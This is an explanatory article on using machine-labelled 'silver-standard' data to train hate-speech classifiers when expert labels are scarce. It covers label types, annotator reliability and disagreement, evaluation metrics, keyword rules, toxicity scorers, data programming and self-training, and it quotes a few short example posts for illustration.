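# Silver-Standard Data for Training Hate-Speech Classifiers When Expert Labels Are Scarce

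## What is silver-standard data, and why does hate-speech detection use it?

Silver-standard data are texts that a machine has labelled and no person has checked. Researchers use them to enlarge a training set when labels from people, the gold standard, are too few or too expensive. In hate-speech detection, the texts are mostly social-media posts, and the label marks whether a post is hateful. Researchers usually use these posts to train a classifier, a program that sorts new posts into the same classes.

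Hate speech has no agreed definition. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) follows Twitter's 2022 policy, under which a post is hateful if it incites violence against a protected group or directly attacks one. Protected groups are those defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Insults and swearing that don't target such a group count as offensive but not hateful.

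### The kinds of label

The invented post "Typical Ruritanians, late again and not even sorry" mildly insults the people of a fictional country. It could enter a training set in several ways.

| Term | Meaning | The Ruritanian post |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | A label that people give and that counts as the standard of correctness for the task | Three trained annotators read the post and two call it hateful, so its label is "hateful" |
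| Silver label | A label that a machine gives and nobody checks | A large language model reads the post along with a definition of hate speech and answers "hateful" |
| Weak label | Any cheap, error-prone label, whether from a keyword rule, a classifier or a language model | A rule that looks for slurs finds none and returns "not hateful" |
| Pseudo-label | A silver label that a trained model predicts for an unlabelled post and that then serves for training | A classifier trained on 1,000 gold posts puts the chance of hate at 93%, and the post joins the training set as "hateful" |
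| Synthetic post | A training text that a machine writes | A language model, asked for something similar, writes "Never wait for a Ruritanian" |

These terms overlap. "Weak label" is the broadest, and a pseudo-label is one kind of silver label. A synthetic post differs because its text is artificial, though it can still have a gold label if a person reads and judges it. Even a gold label can be wrong, and one annotator in the table disagreed, perhaps with good reason.

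The model that supplies silver labels is called the teacher, and the classifier trained on them, usually a smaller model, is the student. Training a student on a teacher's predictions is called distillation. In self-training, a classifier is its own teacher and learns from its confident predictions, often over several rounds. The main worry with these methods is systematic error, a mistake that recurs for a recognisable kind of text. For example, if the teacher marks every mention of Ruritanians as hateful, the student can learn to do the same.

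### Where the term comes from

The term "silver standard" goes back to a biomedical project called CALBC (Collaborative Annotation of a Large Biomedical Corpus). In *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*, Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2010) proposed a silver-standard corpus as an alternative to gold corpora, which they called time-consuming and costly to make. They suggested running several existing taggers, programs that mark the names of genes, diseases and the like, over the same text and merging the results.

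A follow-up paper, *Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011), describes the procedure. Four partners tagged 150,000 abstracts from Medline, the database of medical literature. A program then compared their annotations in pairs, sentence by sentence, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Where two annotations were almost identical (a similarity above 0.98 out of 1), it kept the shorter. An annotation entered the corpus if at least two of the four partners agreed on it. The resulting corpus had 1,121,705 annotations in 100,000 abstracts, while hand-made corpora at the time had a few thousand documents at most.

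Two taggers trained on part of this corpus reproduced the annotations in the rest with an average score of about 85%. This suggests that the annotations are consistent, but not necessarily that they are correct. Three of the four original taggers looked names up in dictionaries, often the same ones, so agreement between two of them was not independent confirmation. A name missing from a shared dictionary would also be missing from the corpus annotations, and the score would not count it as an error if a newly trained tagger missed it too.

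Kang, van Mulligen and Kors (2012), in *Training text chunkers on a silver standard corpus*, tested whether such data are useful for training chunkers, programs that divide sentences into noun phrases and verb phrases. They trained three chunkers on 10 gold abstracts, labelled 490 more by a vote among these three and two ready-made chunkers, and then retrained the three on all 500 abstracts. On noun phrases, the score of one chunker, Lingpipe, rose from 65.8% to 80.8%, compared with 78.2% when it was trained on 100 gold abstracts alone. When training started with 250 gold abstracts, adding silver ones raised the score by only 0.4 points.

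The same paper reports an opposite result from Chowdhury and Lavelli, whose gene tagger did worse when trained on gold plus CALBC silver data than on gold alone. Kang and colleagues suspected that the two corpora covered different material, or that the CALBC annotations were not good enough, since gene names are harder to mark than phrases. Judging hate is surely harder than finding noun phrases, so the earlier positive result shows little more than that silver data can help.

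Later papers use the term more loosely. *Mining microbe–disease interactions from literature via a transfer learning model* (2021) built a "silver-standard corpus" using one extraction tool and a list of trigger words, without a vote among systems, and warned that it might contain many wrong annotations. *SynthAVE* (2026), on product data for online shops, reserves "silver" for high-confidence labels without exhaustive human checking, which can include a consensus of human annotators, and calls the output of dictionaries and weak models "bronze". In hate-speech research, *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies "silver label" to synthetic test posts that a language model generated from good examples. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check what the machine did in each one.

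*AHA-Memes* (2026) uses silver-standard data in the ordinary sense. It collected about 71,000 Arabic memes, of which people labeled 5,000 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro labeled the remaining 66,000 or so.

### Why expert labels are scarce

Hate is rare, so most of what an annotator reads is harmless. Estimates of how rare vary considerably, partly because studies count different things. Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues (2020), in *SOLID*, a large machine-labelled dataset, report that fewer than 3% of randomly chosen tweets are offensive, a broader category than hate. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, had annotators label 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, all posted on one day in September 2022. Hate made up less than 2% of every sample and 0.7% on average.

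The 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues drew larger samples from the same day, 30,000 tweets per language, and found that an average of 0.29% were hateful, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. The English sample contained 58 hateful tweets. Most of the drop from the earlier study is probably due to a narrower definition of hate. The earlier study counted attacks on political groups ("Greens are vermin"), which made up as much as 66% of the hate in German, where the rate fell from 1.0% to 0.25%.

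*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports a higher figure from Myanmar. "Low-resource" means that a language has few labelled texts and few tools for processing them. Of the 5,646 Burmese Facebook posts labelled for the study, 225 contained hate, just under 4%. Every post contained at least one of 158 terms from lists of hateful words, so the 4% is the share of hate among posts filtered to find it, not among a random sample.

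At the English rate, a team that wants 1,000 hateful tweets must read about 517,000. Tonneau and colleagues assume that English-language moderators read 100 tweets an hour and earn 20 dollars an hour. If three people read each tweet at that speed and wage, the work takes about 15,500 hours and costs about 310,000 dollars, nearly all of it spent on harmless posts.

Keyword filters reduce the cost of labelling, but they can skew the trained model. When Nkemelu and colleagues ran theirs on new posts, it flagged harmless ones that contained typical hate terms and missed hateful ones that did not. Active learning also saves money by having a model choose which posts people should label next, usually those it is least certain about. Silver labelling keeps the sample as it is and makes it cheaper to label. In the *AHA-Memes* silver set, Gemini-3.1-Pro marked 0.87% of memes as hateful, or about 570.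 At that rate, a machine that wrongly flagged one harmless meme in a hundred would produce more false "hateful" labels than true ones.

Besides cost, possible harm to annotators also constrains labeling. Research links exposure to online hate with worse mental health, and annotators see far more of it per hour in a keyword-enriched sample than they would in an ordinary feed. Each of the 36 annotators in the 2026 audit read 45,000 tweets, for between 5 and 24 dollars an hour. Tonneau and colleagues screened them, warned them about the content and let them withdraw at any time. These precautions don't measure harm, but they limit who can do the work and for how long.

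Many languages also have few people available to label posts. Tonneau and colleagues noted in *HateDay* that most datasets and detection models are for English, and they found no open-source model made for Kenya. Crowdsourcing sites do not reach every country, and annotators need to know local politics as well as the language to understand some posts. For the Burmese project, Nkemelu and colleagues advertised on political Facebook pages, interviewed 12 people and hired eight. Lawyers in Yangon reviewed the guidelines, and the annotators then practiced in pairs for four rounds, during which average agreement rose from 69% to 93%. The project yielded only 225 posts labeled as hateful.

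### Why train a small classifier at all

Training a student classifier on a large language model's labels is useful when there are too many posts for the large model to judge directly. For a researcher with only a few thousand posts, it is often more sensible to have the large model judge them all. Twitter carried 375 million public tweets, including retweets, on the day that both Tonneau studies sampled, or about 4,300 a second.

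The usual student is an encoder classifier, a small language model such as BERT that developers fine-tune (train further on labelled examples) to sort texts into classes. The version used for *SOLID* has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It processes the whole post in parallel and returns a score. A large generative model writes its answer one piece at a time, sometimes after writing out lengthy reasoning. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by researchers at Google, conclude that checking every post with a large generative model is often too slow and expensive for large platforms. They suggest reserving it for cases that are hard for smaller models to classify.

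OpenAI describes much the same arrangement in its own systems. Its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, from October 2025, covers a reasoning model that judges texts against a written policy. The company found such models hard to run on all of a platform's content, and it uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what the reasoning model reviews. In some domains, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, it tunes these classifiers to miss little harmful material, and the reasoning model filters out their false alarms. The technical report adds that a dedicated classifier may also perform better on more complex risks.

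Creating silver data requires running the large model only once over a fixed training set, such as 66,000 memes, instead of on every new post. In 2022, Twitter users published 66,000 posts every 15 seconds.

### How to measure a classifier

Accuracy, the share of posts that a classifier gets right, is nearly useless when one class is rare. If 5 posts in 100 are hateful, a classifier that always answers "not hate" has an accuracy of 95% but finds none of the hateful posts.

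Researchers therefore count the outcomes separately. A true positive is a hateful post that the classifier flags, a false positive is a harmless post that it flags, and a false negative is a hateful post that it misses. From these come the standard measures:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
- **Recall** is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
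- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low.
- **Macro-F1** is the plain average of each class's F1, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

For the class "not hate", the classifier that never flags anything has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.97. For "hate" its F1 is 0. The average is 0.49. Compare a second classifier that catches four of the five hateful posts and wrongly flags six harmless ones:

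| | Always "not hate" | Catches 4 of 5, with 6 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Precision on hate | none flagged | 0.40 |
| Recall on hate | 0 | 0.80 |
| F1 on hate | 0 | 0.53 |
| F1 on "not hate" | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

A classifier that always guesses the same class can beat a useful one on accuracy. A two-class system with a macro-F1 near 0.5 may also have learned nothing, though the exact floor depends on the test set. Rosenthal and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.419 for constant guessing on a set where 620 of 860 tweets are not offensive, compared with 0.816 for BERT.

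Precision also depends on how common hate is in the test set. If the second classifier were used on a random stream with 0.29% hate instead of the toy sample with 5%, and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 40% to under 4%. In 100,000 posts, it would catch 232 of the 290 hateful ones and raise about 6,300 false alarms. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues found a similar drop in practice. They measured average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, and it averaged 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets.

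**ROC AUC** measures how well a classifier ranks posts, rather than how accurate its yes-or-no answers are. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. It does not change with the share of hateful posts, which makes it useful for comparing datasets, but a classifier with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when hateful posts are rare. In the 2026 audit, the best trained classifiers placed about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of their scores, but Tonneau and colleagues found no cut-off that gave both high precision and high recall.

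Raw agreement between two sets of labels, say an expert's and a machine's, can mislead in the same way as accuracy, because two labellers who both nearly always answer "not hate" will nearly always agree. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is the agreement expected if each labeller kept their own rate of "hate" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

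In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments, an expert and a crowd majority agreed on 88.3% of 120 items. The expert called 36 of the items anti-immigrant and the crowd 38, so chance alone would give about 57% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.73. The correction can lower the score much further. Nkemelu and colleagues describe two annotators who label 100 posts, one of which is hateful. One annotator finds it and the other marks everything harmless, so they agree on 99 posts but their kappa is 0.

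**Krippendorff's alpha** also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement, as 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). Unlike Cohen's kappa, which compares two labellers, it works with any number of them, even if some skipped posts. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues had each team of three annotators practise on batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7 before giving them the tweets for the study.

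## How reliable are expert labels, and can cheaper annotators replace them?

An inter-annotator alpha of 0.7 is high for hate speech. Annotators often agree much less, even when they read the same posts under the same instructions. How far a gold label can be trusted depends on who gave it and what they were asked.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers have used "expert" to mean lawyers, trained coders (often students who have learned a labelling scheme), scholars of one kind of hate, and members of the group the hate targets. These groups can label the same post differently.

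Lawyers judge whether a post breaks the law, and most hateful posts do not. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020) examined 425 German tweets labelled as abuse or insults in an earlier dataset. Less than 1% were punishable under the European Union's minimum standard, which covers incitement to hatred or violence against groups defined by race, religion or origin. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three people with legal or criminological training assessed 100 English tweets that crowd workers had labelled hateful. All three considered 4 of the tweets open to prosecution under Greek law, 9 under Italian law and 8 under UK law.

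The three annotators also disagreed with one another. Their average kappa was 0.19 for Greek law and a little over 0.4 for the other two. For example, two saw no clear racial motive in the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", while the third considered the political climate and the reference to the US–Mexico border wall, and judged it prosecutable.

Practising prosecutors seem to be more consistent. Zufall and colleagues asked German public prosecutors to judge 156 invented posts under the German Criminal Code, and the prosecutors agreed with each other far more than laypeople who had only the text of the law. But the prosecutors knew this law from their work, and the posts were written to incite hatred. The annotators in the three-country study had read about the laws for about three hours and judged real tweets with little context. Ten law students working under a law professor for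 *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023) reached an alpha of 0.62.

Members of a targeted group bring a different kind of knowledge to labelling. For *ModelCitizens* (2025), Suvarna, Chance and colleagues collected six ratings for each of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, three from members of the group concerned and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, and posts about Asians as less toxic. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports a mild tendency for annotators to see more hate against their own group than outsiders do. Because the direction of the difference varies, there is no simple correction for outsiders' labels. Suvarna and colleagues argue that members' labels should be the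 gold standard.

Members of the same group also disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Black, LGBTQ+ and women annotators about posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement, measured by alpha, was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur. The groups were small and untrained, and a reclaimed slur from an unknown speaker is among the hardest cases to label. Still, a team that recruits one or two members of a community can't assume that other members would give the same labels.

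### Five groups of annotators and one gold standard

In an early comparison, *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem used feminist activists as experts and crowd workers as amateurs. The amateurs labelled more tweets as hate speech, and classifiers trained on the experts' labels did better.

In *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026) compared how five groups of annotators labelled 494 German-language comments from two Swiss newspapers, including some that moderators had hidden or deleted. At least three people from each group labelled every comment. They first decided whether it was harmful and, if so, whether it was hate speech, which attacks people for who they are, or toxic, with no such target. The majority of three votes became the group's label.

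Three of the paper's co-authors produced the gold-standard labels. They labelled the comments separately, agreed on close to 80% of them (an alpha of 0.73), and discussed the rest until they reached consensus. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, on 100 or 250 comments, using one group's labels at a time, and compared its labels with the experts'.

| Annotators | People | Alpha, harmful or not | Alpha, three classes | F1 of the model after 100 labels | F1 after 250 labels |
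|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained research assistants | 3 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Activists from an NGO | 107 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Crowd workers, Prolific | 53 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Citizen scientists | 24 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Crowd workers, Appen | 17 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The F1 scores are for detecting harmful comments and are calculated from the counts of correct and incorrect answers in the supplement by Umansky and colleagues. Without tuning, the model scored 0.79.

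The research assistants' own labels came closest to the experts', with an F1 of 0.84 on harmful comments and 0.71 on the three-way task. No other group beat the untuned model on either task. Umansky and colleagues rank the citizen scientists' labels as the furthest from the experts', although the Appen workers agreed least among themselves. The citizen scientists distinguished harmful comments from harmless ones fairly well but had trouble separating hate speech from toxic speech. The activists were usually right when they called a comment harmful, but they missed more harmful comments than any other group, possibly because people with a high threshold for calling something hate often won the majority vote.

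Only the research assistants' labels improved on the untuned model, and it took 250 labels to improve performance on harmful comments. F1 on those comments reached 0.83 because false alarms fell from 106 to 40. Umansky and colleagues describe this as a gain in precision with no notable loss of recall, but the tuned model missed 39 of the 238 harmful comments, up from 12 before tuning. The activists were cautious about labelling comments harmful, and the model tuned on their labels learned that caution. It raised only 18 false alarms but missed 105 harmful comments, a much larger shift than with the research assistants' labels.

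The comparison has two weaknesses. The untuned model scored 0.79 with the instructions that the human annotators had used, but only 0.54 with the instructions used for tuning. Tuning on any group's labels improved on the lower score. The counts also add up to all 494 comments, so the test seems to include the comments that the model was tuned on. That would especially favour the research assistants' labels, because a model that memorised them would give answers close to the experts'. Better labels plausibly produce a better model, but a four-point gain under these conditions is weak evidence of how much tuning adds.

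The untuned score may matter more to anyone thinking of buying cheap labels. Without tuning, a small model from 2024 matched or beat four of the five groups, and labels worse than the model's own are unlikely to improve it much. Labels would probably have to be even better to help today's stronger models. But crowds can do better on a narrower question, as they did in the TikTok study when they judged whether comments were anti-immigrant.

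### Enforcing one definition or recording many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to run annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one definition from written guidelines, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, they give their own opinions, as in a survey. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets do neither properly, so nobody can tell whether a disagreement between annotators is a mistake or a difference of opinion.

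The study tested the difference on 60 British crowd workers, in three groups of 20. All labelled the same 200 tweets, chosen because earlier annotators had split two to one on them.

- The first group said whether they personally felt that a tweet was hateful. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.20.
- The second group set their feelings aside and applied detailed guidelines, and reached 0.78.
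- The third group had the same question as the second but only a short definition, and managed 0.15.

A two-line definition did not improve agreement, but detailed guidelines improved it a great deal, even among crowd workers. The labels made with detailed guidelines could still be wrong, because people can follow bad guidelines consistently.

Splitting a judgement into steps can also help. Zufall and colleagues turned the legal test into a decision tree with separate questions on whether a post refers to a protected group and whether it incites hatred or violence. Laypeople who used the tree agreed more with each other and with the prosecutors than those who worked from the text of the law. In the full dataset, two laypeople agreed with a kappa of 0.53 on the target group and 0.56 on the conduct, but only 0.33 on whether the post was punishable, which depends on both.

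Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023), in *Antisemitic Messages?*, took prescriptive annotation further than most. Their eight annotators had all taken a course on antisemitism or researched it. They applied the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which more than 30 governments and international organisations have endorsed or recommended. The team divided the definition into 12 paragraphs, and anyone who called a tweet antisemitic had to pick the one that applied. Annotators could also tick a box to say that they personally disagreed with the definition in that case, which let them record their own opinion separately from the label. They saw each tweet on Twitter, with its thread, images and links, and met every week to discuss difficult ones.

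Jikeli and colleagues had two annotators label each tweet for antisemitism, with a kappa of 0.66 before discussion. The annotators then discussed all their disagreements, some of which came from fatigue or from missing part of the message, and resolved almost all of them. The published set has 6,941 tweets, 18% of them antisemitic, and leaves out the few on which the pair never agreed. Leaving these out makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the set a slightly easier test than real use, where a classifier has to handle such tweets too.

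### Soft labels

Most teams settle disagreements by majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that use it. A soft label instead records the share of annotators who chose each label. Two of three annotators called the Ruritanian post hateful, so its majority label is "hateful" and its soft label is 0.67 hateful, 0.33 not.

The two labels train a classifier differently. If the classifier gives the post a probability *p* of being hateful, the training penalty is −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)], where *q* is the target. With the majority label, *q* is 1, and the penalty keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. With the soft label, *q* is 2/3 and the penalty is lowest when *p* is also 2/3, so the classifier learns to give posts like this one intermediate probabilities.

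In practice, soft labels help only modestly. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained BERT with majority labels and with soft labels on HateXplain, about 20,000 posts that three crowd workers each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. With majority labels, BERT correctly classified 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they did not. Soft labels left both figures almost unchanged, but they lowered BERT's average confidence from 71% to 65% on posts it misclassified where annotators had split between hateful and offensive. A third version, which learned to predict the labels of 106 annotators separately and averaged the results, was even less confident but classified fewer of the disputed posts correctly.

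Muhumuza and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the problem lies in the annotation and that no training method will fix it. They scored every version against the majority label, and when the vote is two to one, a single changed vote can reverse that label. Some of the drop on disputed posts therefore comes from the way they measured performance.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, also compared predictions with the annotators' votes, using 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, each labelled for sexism by three native speakers of its dialect. Training on soft labels brought encoder classifiers' predictions closer to the votes on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones, while macro-F1 stayed about the same. The classifiers still couldn't reliably identify contested comments.

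### Is disagreement information or error?

Korre and colleagues think that all their experts may be right. If one annotator considers the political background of "Deport them all!" and two do not, a majority vote discards a reasonable reading. It can also discard the same people's views repeatedly, since outsiders will usually outvote members of a small group. Some researchers have therefore changed how they score systems. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a contest for systems that learn from disagreement, dropped single-label scoring and now scores systems on how well they predict the split of votes or each annotator's answers. The choice of scoring can change who wins. Bazaid and Zubiaga note that in a 2023 contest on sexist tweets, the team that came first against one kind of label came only 14th to 16th against the other.

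The case for a single answer is partly practical, since a platform has to remove a post or leave it up, and a court has to convict or acquit. Röttger and colleagues point out that a company with a content policy needs training data that follow the policy, and that outsiders can read written guidelines and object to them. Some disagreement is also just error. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, observe that people's judgements are rarely consistent over time, so an annotator may disagree with their own earlier label. Muhumuza and colleagues admit that with three votes per post, a two-to-one split could be a real difference of opinion or one person misreading.

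For a classifier that enforces a policy, the second view seems right that labels should come from people applying that policy, not from a poll on what feels hateful. The team can still keep the individual votes, which take almost no space to store. If it keeps only the majority label, it can't later find out which posts had close votes.

### Why disagreement limits what silver labels can be shown to do

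Researchers measure the accuracy of silver labels by comparing them with expert labels, so random variation in the expert labels lowers the machine's score. Suppose that all experts agree on 80% of posts, and that 60% of experts would label each of the remaining posts "hateful". If three experts vote independently on one of these disputed posts, the の majority will choose "hateful" about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). A machine that always gave the answer most experts favour would then match the panel on all the clear posts and 65% of the disputed ones, for an expected score of 93%. The missing 7% would come from panels that voted against the majority of all experts, not from the machine's mistakes. With nine experts per post instead of three, the machine's score would rise only to about 95%.

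A machine that reliably scored above 93% against the panel of three would not be more accurate. It would have learned those three people's habits, perhaps because it was trained on their labels.

The 20% in this example is close to the share of comments on which the Swiss experts initially disagreed. They resolved these disagreements by discussion, which can correct a misreading, but another panel might have resolved some of them differently. Of 69 disputed comments that at least one expert had first called hate speech, 47 were finally labeled hate speech, 8 toxic and 14 harmless. A model that labeled one of those 14 as hate speech would be wrong by the gold standard, even though at least one expert had initially given it the same label.

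The limit is usually tighter for the hateful class than for posts overall, because annotators disagree more often about hateful posts. In the HateXplain test set, annotators split on 51% of the posts labelled hateful and 36% of those labelled normal. Stronger models also have this problem. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested models including GPT-5.6 Terra, from 2026, and found that errors were more frequent on contested comments.

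A machine can agree with an expert consensus more often than a single expert does, because a consensus evens out one person's mistakes. Some agreement tests for machine annotators therefore check whether the machine does as well as one more expert would. A team can also report accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed posts, since contradicting experts who all called a post harmless is good evidence that a silver label is wrong, while contradicting a two-to-one majority is very weak evidence.

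## How can a small labelled set be extended without a large language model?

Researchers were making silver labels for abusive posts well before large language models could. The older methods range from word lists to groups of classifiers that label posts for one another. All of them take little compute to run on millions of posts, and researchers now use some of them alongside a language model.

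### Keyword rules

The simplest labeller is a word list. It labels a post "hateful" if the post contains a listed slur, and otherwise either labels it "not hateful" or leaves it unlabelled. The Ruritanian post contains no slur, so a rule that labels every post would wrongly add it to the training set as "not hateful", while a rule that can abstain would leave it out.

Abstaining does not reduce false alarms, such as flagging a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. It also leaves a training set in which every hateful post contains a listed word, so a student model can fit the set by relearning the list.

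The 14,100 hand-labelled English tweets in the widely used Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) also came from searches for keywords that often accompany offensive language. Rosenthal and colleagues think this made its offensive tweets more explicit and easier to classify.

### Ready-made toxicity scorers

A toxicity scorer is a classifier that someone else has already trained. It returns a number for each text, which researchers turn into a label by choosing a cut-off. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017. It still runs in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw stopped handling requests from new users in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

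Many existing datasets contain Perspective labels, so the labels' weaknesses will outlast the service. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. One problem is that toxicity is not the same as hate speech, since Jigsaw's definition of toxicity covers rude or unreasonable comments that may drive people out of a discussion, whether or not the comments attack a protected group. Perspective has a separate score for identity attacks, which is closer to hate speech, but some researchers used the general toxicity score to study other concepts without mentioning the mismatch.

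The cut-off is often arbitrary too. Many papers use 0.7, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would find the post toxic, or that 70% of posts with that score are toxic. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of texts that was half toxic, unlike any real stream of posts.

The labels also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Parts of a silver dataset scored at different times may therefore follow different standards. Standards also differ between languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

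Some projects trained classifiers on Perspective's labels and then used Perspective to test them. A classifier that had copied Perspective's mistakes would do well on such a test.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help researchers check old results but not label new posts. They found no replacement for Perspective with both a fixed version and a clearly stated scope. Detoxify, an open-source scorer, was trained on Jigsaw's public data and reflects the definition of toxicity used there. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing the name. For new projects, they recommend clearly versioned open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

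### Data programming

A team may have several weak sources of labels, such as a slur list, a toxicity scorer and a rule that looks for phrases like "all Ruritanians are". These sources will sometimes disagree. A majority vote gives them equal weight, though they are rarely equally accurate, and measuring each one's accuracy would seem to require gold labels.

In *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), users write labelling functions, small programs that return one class, the other class or nothing. The method estimates each function's accuracy without gold labels, using how often it agrees with the others.

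The simplest case shows why this is possible. Suppose three rules label the same posts, with unknown accuracies *a*, *b* and *c*, and make their mistakes independently. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first pair agrees at a rate of *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Rearranging gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

Each of the three pairs of rules gives an equation like this, and three equations are enough to find the three accuracies. If *a* and *b* agree on 74% of posts, *a* and *c* on 66%, and *b* and *c* on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2*a* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *a* is 0.9. In the same way, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.7. (The equations also allow 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so we have to assume that the rules do better than chance.) Ratner and colleagues use a more general method that finds the accuracies that make the observed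 outputs most probable, and it also handles rules that abstain.

The estimated accuracies then determine each post's label. Say the best rule returns "hateful" and the other two return "not hateful". If both classes are equally common, the probability of hate is

(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.49.

A majority vote would have given "not hateful", whereas data programming uses the 0.49 much like a soft label to train the student.

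Hate speech fits the simple model's assumptions badly. The model assumes that the two classes are equally common, but if only 5% of posts are hateful, the 0.49 in the example should be about 0.05. It also assumes that each rule is equally accurate on both classes, but a slur list may be right about most posts it flags and still miss most of the hate speech.

Dependence between rules is an even bigger problem. Two word lists that share half their entries will agree often, and the method will count that agreement as evidence of accuracy, as happened with overlapping dictionaries in the CALBC corpus. Ratner and colleagues let users declare which rules depend on each other. Their guarantee also requires that, once the rules' outputs are known, the wording of a post gives no further information about its class. That can't be true of a slur list, since the words around a slur often show whether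 someone is using it as an insult or objecting to it.

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the method into a complete system that also learns which labelling functions are correlated. Users write the functions, the system estimates their accuracies and combines their outputs into probabilities, and a classifier trains on those probabilities. One of the functions can be an existing classifier, even if it is biased or was trained on a different dataset.

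Weighting the rules improved final performance by an average of 5.81% over an unweighted combination. For some tasks a majority vote works just as well, and Snorkel is designed to predict when it will. On four public datasets, models trained with Snorkel came within an average of 3.60% of models trained on large hand-labelled sets. The tasks included extracting facts from biomedical papers and classifying medical images. A rule such as "the word 'causes' stands between a chemical and a disease" covers much of the first task, but few rules for detecting hate would work as well.

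The approach is still in use. *DALL* (2026) combines data programming with active learning and large language models.

### Self-training

Self-training needs no rules, only a small gold set and a pile of unlabelled posts. Leite, Scarton and Silva (2023), in *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks*, used a typical version of the loop:

1. Train a teacher on the gold posts alone.
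2. Have the teacher predict a class and a probability for every unlabelled post.
3. Keep the posts whose predicted class has a probability of at least 0.80, and set the others aside.
4. Discard posts at random from the larger class until both classes are the same size.
5. Train a student, a model of the same size, on the gold posts and the kept posts together.
6. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2. Stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the score on held-out gold posts no longer improves.

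Leite and colleagues trained four models in sequence, including the first teacher. In step 5, they added the average loss on gold posts to the average loss on silver posts. This gives both sets the same total weight, so a large silver set cannot outweigh a small gold one.

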